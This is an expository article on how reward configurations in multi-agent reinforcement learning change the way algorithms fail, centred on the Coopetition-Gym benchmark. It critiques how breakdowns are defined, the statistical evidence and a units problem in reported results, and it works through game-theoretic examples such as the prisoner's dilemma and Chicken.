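# Failure modes in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how a changed reward changes the way an algorithm breaks

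## Learning agents, mixed motives and reward configurations

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards later. Designers can base the reward only on the agent's own gain, or they can include a share of what the other agents gain.

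The choice of whose gains agents learn from affects how well an algorithm does, and may also affect how it fails. Training can fail because the agents settle into exploiting each other, or because values inside the program grow until the computer can no longer represent them. The largest set of experiments on this comes from Coopetition-Gym, a software platform for games that mix cooperation and competition.

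### Learning alone and learning together

With a single agent, the environment is in some state $s$ at each time step. The agent picks an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Usually a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

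Most of the algorithms that matter here also learn to predict the return. The prediction is a value estimate, and the part of the program that makes it is the critic (the part that picks the actions is the actor). Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give the classic update, known as Q-learning, where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return from taking action $a$ in state $s$:

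$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,]$$

Suppose the current estimate is 20, the reward is 3, the best estimate in the next state is 30, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1. The target is 3 + 27 = 30, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 21. Because 27 of the target's 30 comes from another of the critic's own estimates, an estimate that is too high can push up the next one. The estimates still provably converge when states and actions are few enough to list in a table and the learning rate meets certain conditions. There is no such general guarantee for neural networks, which are usually used for larger problems.

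A run is one complete training of an algorithm, from an untrained network to a finished policy. Chance affects the whole run, from the network's starting weights to the actions the agent tries. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Researchers repeat a run with several seeds because a single success or failure may be luck.

Adding more learners makes learning harder because, as Du and colleagues explain, every improvement in one agent's policy changes the environment for the others. By the time an agent learns the right response to a partner's behavior, the partner may have stopped behaving that way. In independent learning, each agent trains on its own data without accounting for this problem. In centralized training, the critics receive every agent's observations and actions, but each agent later acts only on its own observations.

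### Games with partly shared interests

The standard model for all this is the general-sum stochastic game, also called a Markov game. It has

- $N$ agents and a set of states $S$;
- a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$;
- a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, which gives the probability of each next state when the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$;
- a reward function $R_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ for each agent, and a discount factor $\gamma$.

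"Stochastic" means that the state transitions are random. "General-sum" means that the agents' rewards need not add up to a fixed value. Agent $i$ seeks a policy that maximizes the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$. Because $\mathbf{a}_t$ contains every agent's actions, the best policy for agent $i$ generally depends on what the others are doing, and is called a best reply to their policies.

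Restricting the rewards gives the special cases. In a fully cooperative game, such as robots moving goods around one company's warehouse, all agents have the same reward, $R_1 = \dots = R_N$. The Autonomous Agents Research Group's *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* requires this equality at every time step. In a fully competitive game the rewards sum to zero, as in chess, where one player's win is the other's loss. All games between these two are mixed-motive. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of an online curriculum, defines these as games in which the agents' objectives partly overlap and partly conflict. For example, families who fish the same lake for food all want the fish to survive, but each would prefer that the others limit their catch.

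The middle category covers a wide range of problems. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, object that researchers typically study environments with a single cooperative outcome on which all agents can agree. Often there are several, and the agents rank them differently. For example, two friends want to meet in town but can't communicate, and each prefers a different café. Both are willing to cooperate, but they may still miss each other. Anyone classifying breakdowns will want to separate this case from a refusal to cooperate, even though the scores can look equally bad.

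In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) describe general-sum stochastic games as a good model of many real problems, but add that learning in them has received limited attention.

### From payoff to reward

The definition above gives each agent one reward function but leaves out how that reward is chosen. A fishing family's catch depends on the rules of the lake and on what everybody did, but the experimenter decides whether a learning agent in that family's place should train on its own catch or on the average catch of the whole lake.

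The payoff $p_i$ is what the environment's rules give agent $i$ for the joint action. The reward $R_i$ is the signal the agent learns from, and a reward configuration is the rule that turns payoffs into rewards. Coopetition-Gym has three reward configurations.

Private reward: $R_i = p_i$

Integrated reward: $R_i = p_i + \sum_{j \neq i} D_{ij}\, p_j \;(+\, M_i)$

Cooperative reward: $R_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_j p_j$

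$D_{ij}$ is the interdependence weight, a number from 0 to 1 for how much of agent $j$'s payoff enters agent $i$'s reward. $D_{ij}$ and $D_{ji}$ can differ. $M_i$ is an extra term for trust, loyalty or reciprocity, and only some environments include it.

The platform's best-known pair of weights comes from the joint venture in which Samsung and Sony made liquid-crystal displays between 2004 and 2011. Samsung's reward includes 0.64 of Sony's payoff, and Sony's includes 0.86 of Samsung's, because Sony depended more heavily on Samsung's factories than Samsung did on Sony. Say that in some step Samsung's payoff is 10 and Sony's is 4, and leave $M_i$ out:

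| Reward configuration | Samsung's reward | Sony's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Integrated | 10 + 0.64 × 4 = 12.56 | 4 + 0.86 × 10 = 12.60 | 25.16 |
| Cooperative | (10 + 4) / 2 = 7 | (10 + 4) / 2 = 7 | 14 |

In all three rows, the companies took the same actions and earned the same payoffs, but Sony's reward was 4, 12.60 or 7. Returns computed from rewards therefore can't be compared directly across configurations.

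The incentives also differ. Suppose Samsung can gain 2 by a move that makes Sony lose 3. Under private reward, the move is worth +2 to Samsung. Under integrated reward, it is worth 2 − 0.64 × 3 = +0.08, so Samsung still gains slightly. If Sony does the same to Samsung, it gets 2 − 0.86 × 3 = −0.58, so it does better to abstain. Under cooperative reward, both lose 0.5, whoever makes the move. Cooperative reward turns the training problem into a fully cooperative game, although the underlying payoffs are still mixed-motive.

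The size of a reward can affect learning even when the incentives stay the same. With both weights at 1, each company's integrated reward would be 14 and its cooperative reward 7. The two configurations would rank every joint action identically, so a perfect optimizer would behave the same under both, but a neural network might behave differently when trained on rewards twice as large.

There is some reason to doubt the weights. The platform's designers derived them by coding historical documents for several kinds of dependence, such as supply, intellectual property and governance, and taking a weighted average. They interpret $D_{ij}$ as a measure of how tightly two organisations are bound together, not of goodwill. This distinction makes no difference to the learning algorithm, because an agent that receives 0.64 of its partner's payoff has the same incentives as one that cares about its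 partner at that rate.

$M_i$ is a bigger complication because the loyalty term in the collective-action environments includes a share of the teammates' average payoff, up to 80 percent for a fully loyal agent. Going by the published formulas, switching from private to integrated reward in these environments adds partners' payoffs twice, once through $D_{ij}$ and once through loyalty. This makes it hard to attribute a difference between the two configurations to the interdependence weights alone.

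### The algorithms

Three closely related algorithms use deterministic policies, which output exactly one action for each observation and explore only through added noise. All three use centralized critics and learn from samples drawn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps. In MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), the basic version, each actor shifts its action in whatever direction its critic rates higher. MATD3 adds a second critic and uses the lower of the two estimates to guard against the upward spiral described earlier, and it updates the actor less often. M3DDPG trains each agent as though its partners were about to act in the way most harmful to it.

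MASAC and ISAC are both based on an algorithm called soft actor-critic and have randomized policies. The actor outputs a probability distribution over actions and samples from it. It receives a bonus for keeping the distribution spread out, so that it doesn't settle on particular actions too early. MASAC's critic is centralized, while each ISAC agent has critics that use only its own data.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) also randomizes its actions, but it learns from fresh experience that it then discards, and it limits how far a single update can move the policy. IPPO trains each agent independently, while MAPPO uses a centralized critic. A third variant trains one policy against itself.

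Before updating its policy, an agent using LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness) estimates how its partner's next learning step will respond and takes that response into account. Coopetition-Gym classes LOLA as an independent learner, but the label fits poorly because its implementation of LOLA evaluates the partner's policy directly to make the forecast.

### Coopetition-Gym

"Coopetition" is a term from management research for organisations cooperating and competing at the same time. Coopetition-Gym applies the idea to twenty environments. An agent's action at each step is a single number, the amount it contributes from a fixed endowment. Most environments have two to six agents, and episodes last 40 to 200 steps.

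The environments come in four groups of five. In the first, on interdependence, the relationship between the agents stays fixed during an episode. In one example, a supplier has invested in tooling that only one buyer can use. In the second group, trust changes with behaviour and falls three times as fast as it rises. From a trust level of 0.5, one strongly cooperative step by the partner raises it to 0.55, and one strong defection lowers it to 0.35. The third group covers team production and other collective action, where an agent builds up loyalty by contributing steadily. In the fourth, on reciprocity, each agent's reward depends partly on how its partner's latest contribution compares with that partner's recent average.

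Four environments model documented cases: the Samsung-Sony venture, the Renault-Nissan alliance, the Apache web-server project and Apple's App Store. The designers used their own rubric to score how well each simulation matched the historical record, and the scores ranged from 82 to 98 percent. A good match with history is not evidence about how learning algorithms fail.

For the main experiments, the designers trained sixteen algorithms, which they classify as seven independent learners and nine with centralized training. They trained each algorithm in the environments under all three reward configurations, using seven baseline seeds and keeping its settings unchanged. They later added three or six seeds for some combinations. The platform also includes seven reference policies computed from game theory, two simple rules (act at random, or copy the partner's last move) and 101 policies that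 each contribute a fixed percentage.

The resulting dataset's headline figure of 25,708 training runs overstates the evidence about learning. Twenty environments, sixteen algorithms, three configurations and seven seeds give 6,720 runs. Much of the rest is probably the fixed policies, which learn nothing. Running 101 of them on twenty environments with seven seeds would account for 14,140 runs. The baseline is seven runs for each algorithm in each environment and configuration, so a breakdown that occurs in one run in ten would not appear in any of the seven almost half the time.

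The arithmetic of individual runs, however, seems dependable. The designers ran one seed on two separate groups of machines, and the results matched exactly for all 267 combinations of algorithm, environment and reward configuration that they compared.

In early May 2026, *Benchmark Results* (Pant and Yu, 2026), on the project's website, still listed the full comparison of algorithms as forthcoming with a research paper. The results now available, including the claim that some algorithms break differently under different rewards, are in a technical report from the same month, which does not appear to have been peer-reviewed or revised so far. One of the four earlier papers behind the platform, on interdependence, passed peer review at a 2026 conference on information systems, but it supplies the payoff formulas and has no bearing on the training results.

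The technical report gives inconsistent agent counts for two environments. The Apache environment has five agents in the report's descriptions and six in its account of the breakdowns there. An environment about platform companies and their developers has five agents in one chapter and two in another. These may be clerical errors, but the number of agents determines how many partners' payoffs go into an integrated reward, so anyone reusing the results should take the agent counts from the released data.

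## Deciding what counts as a breakdown, and why a lower score is not enough

A breakdown is a run that fails to meet a minimum the researcher set beforehand. Without that minimum, "failed" means little more than "did worse than hoped". Anyone who picks the cut-off after seeing the results can make almost any algorithm look broken.

A score can be missing for reasons other than a breakdown. The technical report *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) marks runs that produced no valid number differently from runs there was no time to finish. One M3DDPG run in the Apache environment takes about 90 hours, and stopping at a deadline is no evidence that training was going wrong. The report also skips nine combinations that make no sense because the algorithm replaces an agent's partners with their average and the agent has only one partner.

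### Choosing a minimum

The least disputable minimum requirement is that the numbers stay finite. Numerical divergence, the runaway growth of training values mentioned earlier, leaves NaN ("not a number") in the record, but the program keeps running. All 25,708 of Coopetition-Gym's runs ended with the status "success", including some that took days and produced no usable score.

Pant and Yu therefore also record what fraction of a run's logged returns are finite. Of the 8,683 runs with a recorded training history, 8,615 (99.2 percent) have a fraction of 1, and the other 68 are below 0.99. Because a diverged run doesn't recover, the fraction shows roughly when it broke. A run that diverges four fifths of the way through training has a fraction of about 0.8.

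Finite numbers are a weak requirement, though. In the negotiation environment, three of MASAC's seven runs under private reward went badly wrong without producing any NaNs, settling at returns between −14,736 and −6,223.

A reference policy sets a higher bar. Pant and Yu measure an algorithm's distance from one as

$$\text{Gap} = \frac{R_{\text{algorithm}} - R_{\text{reference}}}{|R_{\text{reference}}|} \times 100\%$$

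and a researcher could call any run with a gap below, say, −50 percent a breakdown. The verdict then depends heavily on the reference. For the collective-action environments there are two. In the lower one, every agent free-rides and none can gain by changing its own contribution alone; its average return is 78,840. The upper one is the best the group can do with fixed contributions, and averages 1,295,480. MAPPO averages 89,460, which is 13 percent above the lower reference and 93 percent below the upper one.

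Even the random policy is a hard standard to meet. It draws its contribution uniformly, so it gives half its endowment on average, which is fairly cooperative. In the interdependence group it averages 17,595, more than IPPO (13,489), self-play PPO (13,674) or IA2C, another independent actor-critic method (14,644). In an earlier benchmark of 760 experiments on ten environments, a policy that always contributed 50 percent outperformed all the learning algorithms, according to Coopetition-Gym's documentation. If that policy were the minimum, every algorithm in the benchmark would have fallen short on average, and the label "breakdown" would no longer distinguish one algorithm from another.

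A group can also do well while one member does badly. The standard evaluation function in Coopetition-Gym's *Evaluation Protocol* adds up all agents' rewards, so one agent's gain can cancel another's loss. Detecting this requires a minimum acceptable payoff for each agent, and a natural choice is the payoff an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do.

In the platform's basic payoff formula, an agent with endowment $e$ that contributes $a$ gets $e - a + 20\ln(1+a)$, plus a share of a joint bonus that is never negative. Without the bonus, the payoff peaks at $a = 19$, so an agent with an endowment of 100 can guarantee itself about 141 per step. If it contributes all 100 while its partner contributes nothing, it gets only 92, well below what it could have guaranteed, and its partner gets 100.

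The floor has to apply to payoffs, because an exploited agent can still have a high reward. With an interdependence weight of 0.85, the exploited agent's integrated reward is 92 + 0.85 × 100 = 177, which is well above 141 even though its payoff is only 92.

| Minimum | What it catches | What it misses | What the researcher has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite values | Numerical divergence | Every failure that leaves a number behind | Almost nothing |
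| Reference policy | Poor results for the group | One agent's losses, if another's gains offset them | The policy, and how far below it is too far |
| Floor for each agent | Exploitation | Agents that are all safe but far below what they could achieve together | The level of the floor |

It makes sense to apply all three and record which ones a run fails, because a single pass/fail verdict would discard most of the information needed to classify the failure.

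### Equal averages, different failures

Pant and Yu claim that changing the reward configuration changes how algorithms fail as well as how they score, and call this "an axis of breakdown variation". Breakdown variation is a change between configurations in how often each failure mode occurs, while performance variation is a change in average score or ranking. The claim is interesting only if breakdown variation can't be inferred from performance variation alone.

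Suppose a researcher trains two agents ten times under each reward configuration and scores each run by the agents' total payoff, with 40 as the minimum:

| Reward configuration | Scores | Mean | Mean of the worst three | What happened in the failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Seven at 80, three at 10 | 59 | 10 | Both agents contribute nothing and get 5 each |
| Integrated | Seven at 80, three at 10 | 59 | 10 | One agent gets 20, the other −10 |
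| Cooperative | Ten at 59 | 59 | 59 | No run failed |

The average score is the same under all three rewards. The worst runs distinguish cooperative reward from the other two, but telling private from integrated reward requires looking at what the agents did, because no statistic computed from these scores can separate them.

In the environment that models a platform company and its developers, MATD3's returns fall into two clusters, one around 2,500 to 3,400 and the other around 42,000 to 117,000. No runs fall in between, so the average doesn't match any actual run. The average is also unstable. When Pant and Yu added seeds, the average returns of MATD3 and three other algorithms fell by 59 to 93 percent. A statistical test for more than one cluster supported the split for MATD3 and MADDPG but not for M3DDPG, even though its returns look similar.

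Pant and Yu pooled the reward configurations for this test, which is risky because returns may not be comparable across them. But with five agents and no negative payoffs, integrated reward can inflate a total by at most a factor of five. The gap between the clusters is at least twelvefold, so most of it must come from the agents' behavior.

Diverged runs distort averages in another way. They have no score, so the average leaves them out, which creates survivor bias. If the three failed runs under integrated reward in the example had diverged, the remaining runs would average 80, and integrated reward would look like the best of the three configurations even though three in ten of its runs had diverged. Under private reward in the Apache environment, three of M3DDPG's 13 runs diverged, and the other ten average about 213,000. Counting the diverged runs as zero would lower the average to 164,000,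 though that choice is as arbitrary as leaving them out.

Pant and Yu exclude invalid runs from their averages and mark the affected entries. When results are averaged across environments, this rule can make an algorithm look worse. Under integrated reward, MADDPG averages 152,480 on the collective-action group, while ISAC averages 1,272,300, about eight times as much. But MADDPG has no valid integrated runs in the Apache environment, where returns are more than ten times as high as anywhere else in the group. If MADDPG's average omits Apache, as the rule requires, the fair comparison is with ISAC's average on the other four environments, about 206,000.

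Keeping track of failure modes is also useful in practice because they need different repairs. Dividing every reward by ten might stop values from diverging, but it leaves the incentives unchanged, so a free-rider still has no reason to contribute. Raising the interdependence weight does change the incentives, but it also makes the rewards larger, which might make divergence worse.

### Failure as the low tail of the scores

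A sceptic can accept that averages mislead and still see no need for a separate axis, because the reliability of training can be measured from performance alone. Chan and colleagues proposed such measures in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019). Dispersion across runs is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores. Risk across runs is the mean final score in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. The worst-three column in the example is this measure with $\alpha = 0.3$. Chan and colleagues note that the algorithms with the best median are not always the most reliable.

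*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) builds on these measures to assess how the reward function affects the reliability of training. According to the paper, low dispersion across runs means that fewer runs are needed to find the best agents. A team that trains twenty agents, tests them and keeps the best may not need to know anything else, because it doesn't matter to them why the other nineteen were worse.

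However, measuring the low tail by averaging the worst runs requires a score for each of them, and a diverged run has none. The estimate is also unreliable with few runs. With seven, the worst tenth is less than one run, so the estimate depends entirely on the single worst run.

The disagreement can be put to a test: does the failure mode still tell configurations apart once the score is known? Let $C$ be the reward configuration, $S$ a run's score and $F$ its failure mode, with "none" as one of the options. If scores carry all the information, then for every score

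$$P(F \mid S, C) = P(F \mid S)$$

Breakdown variation is a separate axis to the extent that this equation fails. A researcher can test this by sorting the runs into bands of similar scores and comparing the failure modes within each band. The scores must be total payoffs, so that they mean the same thing in every configuration. The failure modes must be defined by actions and individual payoffs, because a mode defined as "scores below 20" would add no information beyond the score.

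The invented example passes perfectly, because all six runs that score 10 fail in the way typical of their configuration. But if the configuration made no difference and three of the six runs had failed in each way, a split this clean would still occur by chance one time in ten. Ten runs per configuration is too few to establish whether the configuration affects how runs fail, and Coopetition-Gym's baseline is seven runs.

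Divergence is the most dramatic failure on the platform, but it gives only limited support for treating failure mode as a separate axis from score. Every diverged run has the same failure mode and no score, so counting the missing scores instead of dropping them already captures the information. The case therefore depends on failures that leave a finite score, and Pant and Yu report no comparison of those at equal scores. MASAC's negative returns in the negotiation environment don't qualify, because it earns around 24,000 under integrated reward and the difference is plain from the scores. The claim that failure mode is a separate axis is plausible but untested.

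### How much performance varies in Coopetition-Gym

There is more evidence for performance variation. Pant and Yu compare the best independent learner with the best centrally trained algorithm in each environment. In the App Store environment, which has three agents (Apple, a top developer and a marginal one), the independent learner leads by 8.1 percent under private reward. It trails by 1.7 percent under integrated reward and by 3.5 percent under cooperative reward.

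Across the platform, the leader changes between private and integrated reward in 11 of the 20 environments. "Leader" here appears to mean the leading class of algorithms, not the leading algorithm, because Pant and Yu add that in nine of the 11 the change goes the same way as in the App Store. (Their opening summary of the result has it backwards, with centralized training ahead under private reward. The figures contradict that.)

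The leading class changes in 11 of the 20 environments, but it would change in about ten if the two classes were tied everywhere and noise alone decided the leader. The direction of the changes is only slightly better evidence. Nine of the 11 go the same way, and if each change were a coin toss, at least nine would do so about 7 percent of the time. Pant and Yu give no margin of error for the App Store figures. For the reciprocity group, which includes the App Store, the 95 percent interval for the gap under integrated reward runs from −6.8 to +1.5 percent, so it is unclear which class leads.

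They argue that reward size can't explain the reversal, since it would produce a steady shift across the three configurations. The App Store figures do shift steadily, from 8.1 to −1.7 to −3.5, so the argument fails as stated. A better argument against size is that the cooperative result resembles the integrated one, even though cooperative reward is about as large as private reward and integrated reward is larger.

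Pant and Yu also calculate how much of an algorithm's return is due to the interdependence weights:

$$\text{Share due to } D = \frac{R_{\text{integrated}} - R_{\text{private}}}{R_{\text{integrated}}}$$

Pant and Yu report this share for 287 pairs of algorithm and environment. The median is 24.2 percent in the trust group, 29.2 percent in the reciprocity group, 30.9 percent in the interdependence group and 59.7 percent in the collective-action group. Five pairs, all in the trust group, have a negative share, meaning that the return was lower under integrated reward. Pant and Yu conclude that collective action depends most on the weights, and that within this group the share grows with the number of agents $n$, approaching $1 - 1/n$.

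### The units problem

The share measures a change in behaviour only if both returns are in the same units, and the Samsung-Sony example showed that sums of rewards are not. Pant and Yu don't calculate how large the share would be if behaviour stayed the same, but their reward formulas are enough to calculate it.

Let $n$ agents each earn a payoff $p$, let every interdependence weight be $D$, and leave out the extra term for trust, loyalty or reciprocity. Each agent's private reward is $p$. Its integrated reward is

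$$p + (n-1)\,D\,p = p\,[\,1 + (n-1)D\,]$$

If behaviour doesn't change, the share due to $D$ is

$$\frac{(n-1)D}{1+(n-1)D}$$

At $D = 1$ this equals $1 - 1/n$. Pant and Yu present this scaling as a finding, but it follows from the formula without any learning.

The formula also goes some way towards reproducing the differences between the groups. Take $D = 0.5$ everywhere, which is an assumption and not a published value:

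| Group | Agents in its five environments | Median share from units alone | Reported median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2, 2, 2, 2, and 2 or 5 | 33% | 24.2% |
| Interdependence | 2, 2, 2, 4, and 2 or 5 | 33% | 30.9% |
| Reciprocity | 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 50% | 29.2% |
| Collective action | 4, 4, 4, 6, and 5 or 6 | 60% | 59.7% |

The fit is poor for reciprocity, but collective action ranks highest simply because it has the most agents. Its loyalty bonus, which adds partners' payoffs a second time, would raise the share further. Units can't fully explain the reported shares, because the formula never exceeds 83 percent with six agents and the highest reported share is 97 percent.

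Whether the criticism applies depends on which return the platform logged, and the published documents don't settle that. Pant and Yu's appendix on the dataset gives a command for printing the list of recorded fields but not the list itself. The standard evaluation function adds up the rewards the environment gives the agents, and according to Coopetition-Gym's *Quick Start Tutorial*, these "come from integrated utility". Pant and Yu also describe the share as the part of the return attributable to the $D$ terms, which suggests the return contains them.

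But some evidence suggests that the log did not record each configuration's own reward. In a separate experiment of 135 runs, the early returns were identical under all three reward configurations, which shouldn't happen if it did. And four algorithms related to PPO have median shares below 20 percent. With two agents and unchanged behaviour, a share that low would require a weight below 0.25, far lower than the 0.64 and 0.86 of the Samsung-Sony case. Either these four algorithms earned lower payoffs under integrated reward, or the log recorded payoffs in every configuration.

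A policy that always contributes 50 percent could settle it without any training. Its behaviour can't respond to the reward, so if its logged return differs between private and integrated reward, the units differ. In that case the shares need correcting. With equal payoffs, a reported share $s$ means that payoffs changed by the factor

$$g = \frac{1}{(1-s)\,[\,1+(n-1)D\,]}$$

For four agents, a share of 60 percent would mean that payoffs rose by about 32 percent if $D = 0.3$, but not at all if $D = 0.5$.

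Rankings within one configuration are safer, because a common factor cancels out, but unequal weights can still change them. Suppose one algorithm earns Samsung 10 and Sony 4, and another earns them 2 and 12.5. Summed over both companies, the second leads under private reward, 14.5 to 14. Integrated reward counts Samsung's payoff 1.86 times in the total and Sony's 1.64 times, so the first leads, 25.16 to 24.22, even though neither algorithm has changed. Private and cooperative returns avoid this problem because both add up to the total payoff. The App Store reversal between private and cooperative reward, from +8.1 to −3.5 percent, is therefore better evidence of a change in behaviour than the reversal between private and integrated reward.

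The same mistake can make breakdowns appear to vary with the reward when the agents' behavior hasn't changed. Suppose a researcher counts any run with a total return below 20,000 as a breakdown, and two agents earn payoffs of 8,000 each. For the same actions, their total is 16,000 under private reward and, with $D = 0.5$, 24,000 under integrated reward, so only the private-reward run counts as a breakdown. Logging each agent's payoff in every run, whatever reward the agent trains on, prevents this.

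## Predicting from the payoffs which breakdown to expect

Changing the rewards changes the game that agents learn, even if the environment's rules stay the same. Game theory can therefore suggest how a run is likely to fail before anyone trains an agent.

### One dilemma, three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Under private reward, defection dominates because it earns an agent more whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both agents therefore end up with 1, although they could each have had 3 by cooperating.

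Now give both agents the integrated reward with the same interdependence weight $D$ and no extra term for trust or loyalty. An agent's reward becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $3 + 3D$ | $5D$ |
| Agent defects | $5$ | $1 + D$ |

Against a cooperating partner, cooperation is the better choice when $3 + 3D > 5$, which means $D > 2/3$. Against a defecting partner, it is better when $5D > 1 + D$, which means $D > 1/4$. These two thresholds divide the possible weights into three ranges, each with a different game. The table gives each game's pure Nash equilibria, the pairs of actions in which each action is a best reply to the other.

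| Weight | Game | Pure equilibria | Payoffs | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D < 1/4$ | Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| $1/4 < D < 2/3$ | Chicken | One defects, the other cooperates | 5 and 0 | 5 |
| $D > 2/3$ | Cooperation dominates | Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 |

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other. Each wants to keep going if the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash.

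When $D$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the outcome at a pure equilibrium changes from mutual defection to exploitation, and the total payoff rises from 2 to 5. The exploited agent has no incentive to change, because its reward is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and defecting would lower it to 1.5. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the minimum required. If each agent must receive at least 1, the payoff it can guarantee itself by defecting, then mutual defection meets the minimum and exploitation doesn't. If the minimum is a total payoff of 4, exploitation meets it but mutual defection doesn't.

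This is a case of breakdown variation, but the totals of 2 and 5 are enough to tell the two failures apart, so it doesn't show that failure modes give information beyond the score.

Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent cooperates with probability $(4D-1)/(1+D)$. At $D = 0.5$ this is 2/3. On average, the agents then both cooperate in four rounds out of nine, both defect in one, and in the other four one exploits the other. Chance decides which agent is exploited, so each averages 2.56, and their total of 5.11 is slightly higher than at the pure equilibria. The payoffs alone don't determine whether learners will reach this equilibrium or one where the same agent is always exploited.

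Unequal weights can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the two agents in the dilemma have the Samsung-Sony weights of 0.64 and 0.86. The agent with 0.86 always cooperates because its weight is above 2/3. The agent with 0.64 is just below 2/3, so it defects against a cooperator. In the only equilibrium, the agent with 0.64 gets 5 and the agent with 0.86 gets 0. The actual Samsung-Sony environment has different payoffs, so this result doesn't predict what happens there, but it is a reason to check whether the agent with the higher weight is the one that gets exploited.

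Under cooperative reward, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does. Cooperation dominates, as it does at $D = 1$.

### Whether learners reach an equilibrium

Agents have no incentive to leave an equilibrium, but learning won't necessarily take them to one. *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* (Wunder, Littman and Babes, 2010) works out what Q-learning does in every game with two players and two actions. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the higher estimated value and tries the other at a rate set by ε. The analysis assumes that agents don't condition on earlier rounds, that learning steps are infinitely small, and generally that the value estimates start as high as the payoffs allow.

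Two-player games can be divided into six classes by their equilibria and by whether some other outcome would give both players more than the worst equilibrium does. If no such outcome exists, the learners converge to an equilibrium. Otherwise they may not converge, and they never do when the game's only equilibrium is mixed.

The worked dilemma passes through three of these classes as $D$ rises. When $D$ is below 1/4, both agents prefer mutual cooperation to the equilibrium, so Q-learning may or may not converge. The same is true in the Chicken range, where mutual cooperation gives each agent $3 + 3D$ and the exploited agent gets only $5D$. When $D$ is above 2/3, the equilibrium is the best outcome for both agents, and learning converges to it.

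Wunder and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma with a top payoff of 4 instead of 5. At first both agents cooperate. Through occasional exploration, one agent learns that defecting against a cooperator earns a higher payoff, and it starts to defect. The other agent's value estimates fall, and for a while play alternates between mutual cooperation and one-sided defection. Eventually defection becomes the better choice for the exploited agent too, and it starts defecting. The first defector's estimates then fall until cooperation looks best to both agents, and the cycle restarts. The two agents average about 2.75 and 2.45, compared with 1 at the equilibrium.

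A run that never settles hasn't necessarily broken down. In this game, the agents that converge are the ones that do badly, so a researcher who treated convergence as success would get the labels backwards.

Such good outcomes may not last. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) concludes that simple Q-learners that keep exploring earn profits above the competitive level only in the short run, although they can get stuck in such outcomes if exploration fades away. Wunder and colleagues model learning as a deterministic process in infinitely small steps, while the later paper models it as a random process. In practice, the same algorithm might look cooperative after a short training run but not after a long one.

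The way agents explore also affects whether learning converges. Under Boltzmann exploration, the probability of an action rises smoothly with its estimated value. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) finds that for any nonzero exploration rate, learning converges to a point where the agents still use both actions, and that above a critical rate there is only one such point. Changing the exploration rule can therefore turn endless cycling into convergence even when the rewards stay the same. This contrast depends on how the learner is modeled, since *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) describes transient cooperation and oscillations in a different model of the Boltzmann learner.

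### The size of the reward

*A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) analyses a model that lets us calculate how the size of the reward affects learning when the incentives stay the same.

The model is experience-weighted attraction, a learning rule from experimental economics. Each action has an attraction $Q$, a running total of what the action earned or would have earned. At every step the agent discounts the old total by a fraction $\alpha$, then picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$. A larger $\beta$ makes it favour the action with the highest attraction more strongly. In the basic version, the agents play many rounds between updates so that random variation averages out.

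In a symmetric game, two numbers describe the payoffs. With $a$ and $b$ as the top row of the reward table above and $c$ and $d$ as the bottom row, they are

$$A = \tfrac{1}{4}(a + d - b - c), \qquad B = \tfrac{1}{4}(a + b - c - d)$$

$B$ measures how much better one action is overall. $A$ measures how much an agent gains from matching its partner's action, and it is negative when the agent would rather do the opposite. If $|B| > |A|$, one action dominates. If $|A| > |B|$ and $A$ is negative, the game is like Chicken. For the dilemma, $A = -(1+D)/4$ and $B = (7D-3)/4$, so $|A| = |B|$ at $D = 1/4$ and $D = 2/3$, the thresholds found earlier.

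The points at which learning can settle depend on $\beta A/\alpha$ and $\beta B/\alpha$, so doubling the rewards has the same effect on them as doubling $\beta$. This is easiest to see at $D = 3/7$, in the Chicken range, where $B$ is zero and $A$ is about −0.36. Pangallo and colleagues prove that when $B = 0$ and $\beta|A|/\alpha \le 1$, the agents settle into using both actions equally often. At this value of $A$, the condition holds for $\beta/\alpha$ up to about 2.8. Above that limit, the even mixture becomes unstable and the agents drift towards an outcome where one exploits the other.

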